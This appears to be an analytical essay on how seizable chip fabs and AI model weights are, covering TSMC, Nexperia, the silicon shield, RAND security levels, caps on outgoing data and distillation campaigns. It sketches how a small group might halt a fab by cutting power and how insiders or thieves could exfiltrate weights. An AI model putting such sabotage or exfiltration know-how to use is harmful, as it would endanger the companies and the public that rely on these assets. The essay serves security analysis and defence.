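A single fab costs more than $20 billion, according to Electronics360, but for someone who has already captured one, the main obstacle is running it. Making chips takes more than 1,000 steps, and even TSMC can need up to a year after installing the machines to get a production line working properly, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years.

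The staff also rely on suppliers and chip designers abroad. In a 2022 interview with CNN, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that nobody could control the company by force, because its fabs need a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software. He had an interest in saying so, but the list is accurate. Taiwan News reports an estimate that Japan supplies about half of the industry's materials. An occupier could keep making chips for which the fab already had masks (the stencils for each layer), but it would get no new designs from Nvidia or AMD, so its products would soon be out of date.

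America's allies do not control every input. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. A Chinese occupier would therefore have some supplies that another occupier might lack, but would still need ASML's parts and Japan's chemicals.

Weight is a misleading guide to how lootable the equipment is. A standard EUV machine costs roughly $200 million and weighs about 180 metric tons. ASML's newest type, High-NA, costs about $380 million and weighs about 150 tons. The table values wafers in two ways. The first uses TSMC's average price in 2025, when it shipped 15 million wafers and took in about $122 billion. The second uses TSMC (2022), which expected two Arizona fabs to make over 600,000 wafers a year for end products worth more than $40 billion. A bare wafer weighs about 128 grams.

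| Item | Value | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV machine | $200 million | 180,000 kg | $1,100 |
| High-NA EUV machine | $380 million | 150,000 kg | $2,500 |
| TSMC wafer, average price | $8,100 | 0.128 kg | $63,000 |
| Arizona wafer, by value of end products | $67,000 | 0.128 kg | $520,000 |

A High-NA lithography machine is worth somewhat more per kilogram than a rack of AI chips. But anyone with power, cooling and a competent technician can run a rack, while ASML's own engineers need months to assemble a lithography machine. A stolen machine would have hardly any buyers, like Congo's hand-dug uranium ore, and none of them could get ASML to repair it. A government might still want one to take apart and copy.

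Wafers are much more tempting to steal. A fab moves them in sealed boxes of 25, and one person could carry a box containing chips for $1.7 million worth of end products. TSMC would be paid about $200,000 for the box at its average price, and a thief would get even less, because somebody still has to cut, test and package the chips. A partly processed wafer is nearly worthless outside the fab. Finished chips score medium for lootability, like the accelerators in a data center, while the fab itself scores low.

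The inventory that an army could try to carry off from TSMC was worth roughly $12 billion at cost in the second quarter of 2026, including raw materials and half-made wafers. This estimate is implied by the company's revenue of $40.2 billion, gross margin of 67.7% and 87 days of inventory. The sum is large compared with what is looted in civil wars, but TSMC earns that much revenue in four weeks.

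### What it takes to stop a fab

Wafers spend months in production, and an interruption can ruin many of them at once.

| Date | Fab | Cause | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | TSMC, Taiwan | Computer virus on a new machine | About 3% of a quarter's revenue, by its first estimate | About 3 days |
| January 2019 | TSMC, Tainan | Contaminated photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical | $550 million in quarterly revenue | Made up the following quarter |
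| June 2019 | Kioxia and Western Digital, Japan | 13-minute power cut | About 6 exabytes of flash memory (Western Digital's share) | About a month |
| February 2021 | Samsung, Texas | Loss of power in a winter storm | 71,000 wafers | About six weeks |
| April 2024 | TSMC, Taiwan | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | NT$3 billion (about $90 million) after insurance | Over 70% of machines within 10 hours |

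An earthquake that brought down buildings elsewhere in Taiwan stopped production at TSMC for a few days, while a power cut lasting only minutes disrupted the Japanese plant for a month. That plant makes memory and may have been unlucky, but the comparison suggests that reliable power matters more than strong walls. None of these stoppages was deliberate, so they show how long a fab takes to recover, but not how easily a small group could get past its backup power and guards.

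A dozen people who cut the power lines and disabled the backup supply might stop one campus for several weeks, and a second attack in the same year would take the total past the 30 days needed for a high score. Such attacks would be much harder than blowing up a remote pipeline, but not impossible, since the 2018 virus got in when staff installed a machine without scanning it first. One campus therefore scores high for obstructability, though I am quite unsure of that score, and Taiwan's fabs as a group score medium.

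TSMC has a lot to protect in its fabs. It earns about $440 million a day, so losing half its output for a month would cost it $6.6 billion. Its advanced lines are fully booked, so it could not easily make up the lost output later.

### Stopping a fab from abroad

Suppliers can stop a fab by refusing to send parts, chemicals or engineers, though it will keep running until something breaks or a chemical runs out. This isn't obstruction in Ross's sense, because only a company with a near-monopoly or the government that regulates it can do it, but it gives them the same leverage.

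They may also be able to act faster. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this. Neither company has shown publicly how the shutdown would work. An occupier might try to prevent it by disconnecting the machines from the network, but they would then also lose access to ASML's diagnostics.

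Shutting down the EUV machines would end the production of leading-edge accelerators but leave a large business in chips for cars, appliances and older electronics, provided other suppliers kept delivering. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC got 66% of its wafer revenue from processes at 5nm and below, which need EUV, and the other 34% from older processes that mostly don't.

### Nexperia: the company without the chain

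In 2025 the Dutch government tried to control the chipmaker Nexperia through its head office in Nijmegen. Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the hundred. On September 30 the government invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production to China. A week later a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management.

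Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its European output in China, mainly in Dongguan. On October 4 China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. China began to grant exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but by then Nexperia's head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. In December Honda was still halting production for lack of chips, and a headline in SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) linked the shortage to Nexperia's supply.

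A year later the company has in effect split. The court-appointed managers say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026), and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. It is also seeking $2 billion in damages, alleging that Wingtech and others built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim.

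The Dutch and Chinese governments can each give orders only to the part of Nexperia on their own soil. On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and to withdraw parts of a lawsuit in Dongguan, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A Dongguan court has frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan.

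Under the rules used here, Nexperia would count as easy for a government to capture, because it has one owner and low lootability. But that rating assumes the government can reach the whole chain of production, which it often can't with a chipmaker. Nexperia's chips are also about the easiest kind to replace, so both halves of the company could look for new partners. If TSMC and ASML were split in the same way, neither could replace the other as easily.

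### Ratings for each taker

| Taker | One leading-edge campus | All of Taiwan's leading-edge fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government, or a faction that seizes it | High | High |
| Foreign state occupying the area | Low | Low |
| Small armed or criminal group, for income | Low | Low |
| Small armed or criminal group, for leverage | High | Medium |

The rating for an occupier is lower than the medium or high that the rules would give because the fabs are so concentrated. An army could take a data center's servers home and use them, but moving a fab's machines would mean rebuilding the fab without help from the companies that made the machines. The high rating for a government assumes that foreign suppliers accept that government, and they might not accept a faction that had just taken power by force.

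### Does low lootability protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry helps deter a Chinese invasion, an idea known as the silicon shield. This belief is one reason Taiwan's government refused an American request to move 40% of the island's chip production to the United States, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40% of the island's semiconductor capacity*.

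The silicon shield argument is partly that other countries need Taiwan's chips and would defend the island to keep getting them. It is also that the fabs aren't lootable, because China would wreck them by invading and so couldn't gain by seizing them. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, extends the second argument by proposing that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities itself if China invaded.

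The expected-gain formula shows how much the second argument depends on suppliers. At its second-quarter rate, TSMC earns about $160 billion a year in revenue, nearly all of it from fabs in Taiwan. If an occupier were certain to capture those fabs and could sustain 5% of that revenue for two years, it would take in $16 billion, about a quarter of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. If it lost only the EUV machines and kept the 34% of revenue that doesn't depend on them, it would take in $109 billion over the same period. Neither figure subtracts running costs or the cost of a war.

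So the fabs are a poor reason to invade Taiwan. But China claimed the island for decades before TSMC existed, and a government that wants it for other reasons won't be deterred by being unable to run the factories. The fabs deter such a government only if losing them would hurt it.

China might even want Taiwan's fabs to stop. As with Ross's idle mine, a shutdown could narrow the gap between the two sides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States gets 100 units of advanced chips a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, and China gets 30, 10 of them from Taiwan. If Taiwan's fabs shut down, the United States would have 10 units and China 20. China would have fewer chips than before, but more than the United States. Whether it would accept that loss depends on how much it values its own supply compared with its lead over a rival, and the fabs' low lootability doesn't affect that.

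Building fabs in Arizona weakens the shield because it gives the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. It also makes denial less useful. If 30 of the 100 American units came from Arizona, a shutdown in Taiwan would leave the United States with 30 units to China's 20. That holds only if Arizona can package its own chips by then. At present, a shutdown would cut off much of Arizona's output from the packaging plants it needs in Taiwan.

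## Model weights on the three criteria

The weights of a leading AI model are a file that fits on a pocket-sized drive, whereas a chip fab is too heavy to steal and almost useless without its suppliers. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. The three criteria rest on the assumptions that a resource is in one place at a time and that the holder loses what the taker gains. Neither is true of a file, so each criterion needs some adjustment to give a useful score.

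### What "point-source" means for a file

A lab keeps several complete copies of its weights, for instance in the clusters where researchers work on the model and in the data centers that serve users. The Herfindahl index doesn't work here because the shares must add up to 1. If ten sites each hold the whole file, each has a share of 100%, and the index comes to 10.

Extra copies of a model's weights make them harder to destroy but easier to steal, since a thief needs only one copy. Extra mines, by contrast, make a country's copper harder both to destroy and to seize.

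It makes more sense to count the places that hold a full copy and the people who can access one. On the scale used here, concentration could be high with up to 3 places and 20 people, medium with up to 20 places and 100 people, and low beyond that. The numbers of people are loosely based on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organization RAND. For a lab that wants to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, the study suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 access them directly on an isolated network. That makes at most 70 people, which is medium concentration.

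Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted on cutting access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Practice may be looser than either view suggests. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance in a given year of giving in to bribery, threats or deception. With 100 people, the chance that at least one gives in is 63%, and with 20 it is 18%. If two people have to approve every copy, the thief needs two of them, and the chances fall to 26% and 1.7%. (This assumes that people give in independently of each other, which may not be true if one attacker targets all of them.)

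Weights are still concentrated compared with the rest of a lab's knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the methods and design know-how behind a model, which exist in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A lab can restrict access to a weights file, but not to everything its engineers remember.

### Using the size of the file as a defense

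Value per kilogram has little meaning for model weights, because a thief can send the file over a network without carrying anything, and a second copy on the same drive would not double the drive's value. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive weighing about 50 grams. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. If the file were worth that much, the drive would be worth $4 billion per kilogram, more than 8,000 times as much as average rough diamonds.

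Size matters more for how long the file takes to leave. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. If the lab's equipment lets out at most 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the whole file needs

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days, which gives the lab time to notice.

RAND warns that a thief might not need the whole terabyte. A version with 4 bits per parameter is half the size and still works fairly well, and part of a model may be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. The table includes two annual caps that RAND suggests, 1% for some kinds of research access and 5%, at a higher level of security, for all continuous connections combined.

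| Cap on outflow | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the file per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file per year | 100 years | 10 years |

RAND also describes a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 researchers. One researcher would need 83 years to take out a terabyte, but 50 working together would need 20 months. The group could take out 60% of the file per year, far above the 1% cap, so a limit on each person is not enough without a limit on the total.

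Tight caps on outgoing data are hard to combine with selling a service. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets out about 11 gigabytes a day, while companies that run models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centers, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They propose checking whether a model's answers are ones it would have produced. They estimate that this could increase the time needed to secretly leak a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, though they tested the method on much smaller models.

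Once model weights have been stolen, they are even easier to hide than the gold that Congolese miners swallow, so nearly all of the protection has to work before the theft.

### RAND's security levels

Lootability can be scored without counting guards for deep copper, because people with shovels can't reach it. This doesn't work for model weights, because anyone who can use a computer can copy an unguarded file, so all weights would get the same score for extraction. Weights differ in lootability only because of their security, which RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) grade by the kind of attacker that a system can probably keep out.

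| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND based the levels on interviews with more than 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to get at weights, which range from hacking and bribery to armed break-ins and military takeover. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

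A non-profit task force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), compares the attacker to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would keep weights in "enclaves" with no connection to outside networks. Each enclave would be in a single facility, and its cables would physically limit how much data could leave. This might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues acknowledge. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program with the same goal.

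Enclaves would make weights a point-source resource in Le Billon's sense, and would keep out thieves but give an army a clear target. Encryption can partly solve that problem, because soldiers who carry off the drives can't read the weights if the keys exist only inside tamper-resistant chips.

A home government could order the company to decrypt the file. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret. It adds that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

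### What labs claim, and what thieves have taken

When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize access to weights. The controls were meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

That same month, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the standard was weaker than SL3 in that respect. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, the policy now requires protection against insiders but only recommends SL4, for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*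 explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

A lab's security level can also fall without any change in its defenses. A system that could keep out criminal gangs in 2024 may fail once they have AI that finds flaws in software. Anthropic revised the appendix on weight security in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is (2026), this and much else in the report reflect the growing ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks.

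Few losses of model weights have been confirmed. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. Both leaks seem to have started with people outside the company who had received a copy legitimately, which is another reason to count the people with access to weights as well as the buildings that store them.

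The closest recent case is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Attackers broke in twice in October 2026. Fireworks at first reported no unauthorized access to customers' models, but said in November that the attackers had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). The attackers were a known criminal group looking for money, and they affected a "limited number" of accounts (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

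林 links the attack to a fraud in which criminals resell access to AI models and leave someone else to pay the bill, which can reach $100,000 a day. This suggests criminals may find it easier to make money from stolen access to a model than from stolen weights.

No leading lab appears to have confirmed the theft of a closed model's complete weights. This lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

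### Why copying breaks the 2R result

Capturing a mine can narrow the gap between two sides' incomes by twice what the mine earns (Ross's 2R), because its owner loses it. The owner of copied weights loses only exclusivity, the advantage of being the only one with the model. If x is the share of income that the owner loses because someone else has the model, and k is the share that the thief earns, the gap shrinks by

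(x + k) × R

Suppose a model earns its owner 100 a year. A thief runs a copy, earns 10 a year from it and costs the owner 15 a year in lost customers. The difference between their incomes shifts by 25 in the thief's favor. Seizing a mine with the same income would shift it by 200, because the thief would gain the full 100 that the owner lost.

If the thief publishes the weights for anyone to use, the thief earns nothing, but the owner might lose 60 because customers can get the same model elsewhere for little more than the cost of running it. This is similar to denial, even though the owner's file is intact.

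Theft of model weights can do more than reduce the owner's income. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival country could use stolen weights to erase a technological lead that might be years long, and that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the modified version. A country keeps its lead only while its rival lacks the better model. If one country's best model scores 10 on some measure of ability and its rival's scores 6, a theft raises the rival to 10 and eliminates the lead, even though the first country's model is as good as before.

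### What limits the thief's gain

Model weights are useless without computers to run them. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about six of Nvidia's B200 chips to hold it in memory, so one eight-chip server would be enough for a few users. At the black-market price of $42,000 per chip, that server would cost about $340,000. A criminal group could afford that, but serving millions of people would take a cluster. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which RAND says might be possible to infer from the weights.

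A thief also gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one, and only until free models catch up. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now some months behind the best closed ones. China's AI companies have embraced open-weight models, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say this is closing the gap with the United States.

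In the expected-gain formula, this reduces the years of use. If the free models are six months behind, leaking the complete file at 1 megabit per second takes half of that time. Rinberg and colleagues also note that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

There is good reason not to rely on this. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as labs get close to fully automating AI research, they will get more value from using a frontier model for their own research than from selling access to it. A lab might then keep its best model to itself, well ahead of any free rival. A thief could also use the stolen model to help build a successor, so it could remain useful even after it was out of date. The thief's main limit would then be computing power, because AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model.

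### Distillation: taking value without the file

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It transfers some of the teacher's abilities without giving anyone the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and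 say it has made development significantly faster and cheaper, though the summary gives no figures for either.

Some of the warning's details are hard to reconcile. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and both of those American models came out later that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the warning's dates are wrong. This doesn't disprove the main claim, but it is a reason not to rely on the warning for exactly which company copied which models.

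Limits on outgoing data do very little to prevent distillation. At about four bytes per token, 10 billion tokens come to 40 gigabytes, or 4% of a one-terabyte file, and they leave as answers to customers. The distiller pays for these answers, so the owner's income rises at first, and the loss comes later, when a cheaper competitor arrives.

A distiller gets only part of the model's value. The agencies list particular skills, such as software engineering, mathematics and customer service. A distiller also needs engineers and a cluster to train its own model, so distillation scores low on lootability. It is much less useful to small criminal groups than to a large company.

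A lab can defend itself against distillation by making its product worse. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would also harm any honest customer suspected by mistake. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 not to respond to prompts related to distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*, yet the agencies say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3. The only complete defense is not to sell access, but then the lab loses the income it was trying to protect.

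Several of the six companies publish the weights of some of their models. This makes some of what they learn from their closed models freely available, so a thief would gain less by stealing the closed models' weights.

### Stopping the service instead of the file

Weights alone score low on obstructability, because a lab with copies in several places can keep working if it loses one. But the service customers pay for stops when the campus running it shuts down. Moving a terabyte of weights to another site takes only 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so finding spare chips there is the harder problem.

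Very strict security can make denial easier. RAND's measures for SL5 include having no way to recover a lost encryption key. If someone destroyed every key, the lab would lose the model even if all the copies survived.

A thief who already has the weights can also extort the owner without stopping any flow, by threatening to publish them. The owner should pay at most what exclusivity is worth, and in practice much less, perhaps nothing, because the thief can keep a copy and demand more money later.

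The three criteria don't cover secret tampering. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a lab's most important assets. Confidentiality is roughly the opposite of lootability, and availability is roughly the opposite of obstructability, but integrity has no counterpart among the criteria. Someone who secretly altered a model could influence what it did for its owner without taking it or stopping it, which isn't possible with a shipment of copper.

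### Scoring weights and compute together

The next table scores the weights of one leading model, one large campus, and a campus where the weights are loaded and readable. The weights' concentration score assumes that the lab keeps to RAND's limits for SL3. Their lootability is medium because an unguarded copy is easy to take but can't be sold on an open market as diamonds can.

| Criterion | Weights alone | Cluster alone | Both together |
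|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Medium | High | High |
| Lootability | Medium | Low | Low |
| Obstructability | Low | Medium | Medium |

The combined scores for the campus and the model weights can't be used directly to rate the takers. Running the campus would be the hardest step, but a thief can copy the weights without doing that. A taker should therefore find the two together at least as rewarding as whichever part is easier to capture.

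| Taker | Weights alone | Cluster alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government, or a faction that seizes it | High | High | High |
| Foreign state | High | Medium | High |
| Small armed or criminal group, for income | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Small armed or criminal group, for leverage | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The high rating for a foreign state applies only to the few states that could carry out an operation at the SL5 level and have enough chips to use the weights they stole. Such a state would need an army to capture a campus or a fab, but it could steal weights without occupying anything. The rules would give weights a low rating for a small group seeking leverage, but the group could threaten to publish them, which raises the rating to medium.

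These ratings don't show how much more weights and compute can be worth together. Suppose a taker has 10 units of computing power and could capture a campus with 40 more. Each unit produces 10 a year when it runs the stolen model, and less when it runs the best free model. The table shows the taker's yearly gain over what it could already produce with its own computers and the free model. (The numbers are invented.)

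| Output per unit with the best free model | Gain from weights alone | Gain from cluster alone | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no free model) | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| 6 | 40 | 240 | 440 |
| 9 | 10 | 360 | 410 |

A captured cluster is useless to a taker with no model of its own, unless a free one is available. As free models improve, weights become less worth stealing and chips more worth seizing. The gain from weights also depends on how much computing power the taker already has. In the middle row, a taker with 100 units of its own instead of 10 would gain 400 from the weights instead of 40.

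The table assumes that the taker can run the campus as well as its owner did, which is unlikely. If an occupying army could use only a fifth of the campus's capacity, the cluster alone would be worth 48 in the middle row instead of 240, not much more than the 40 the army could gain by stealing the weights.
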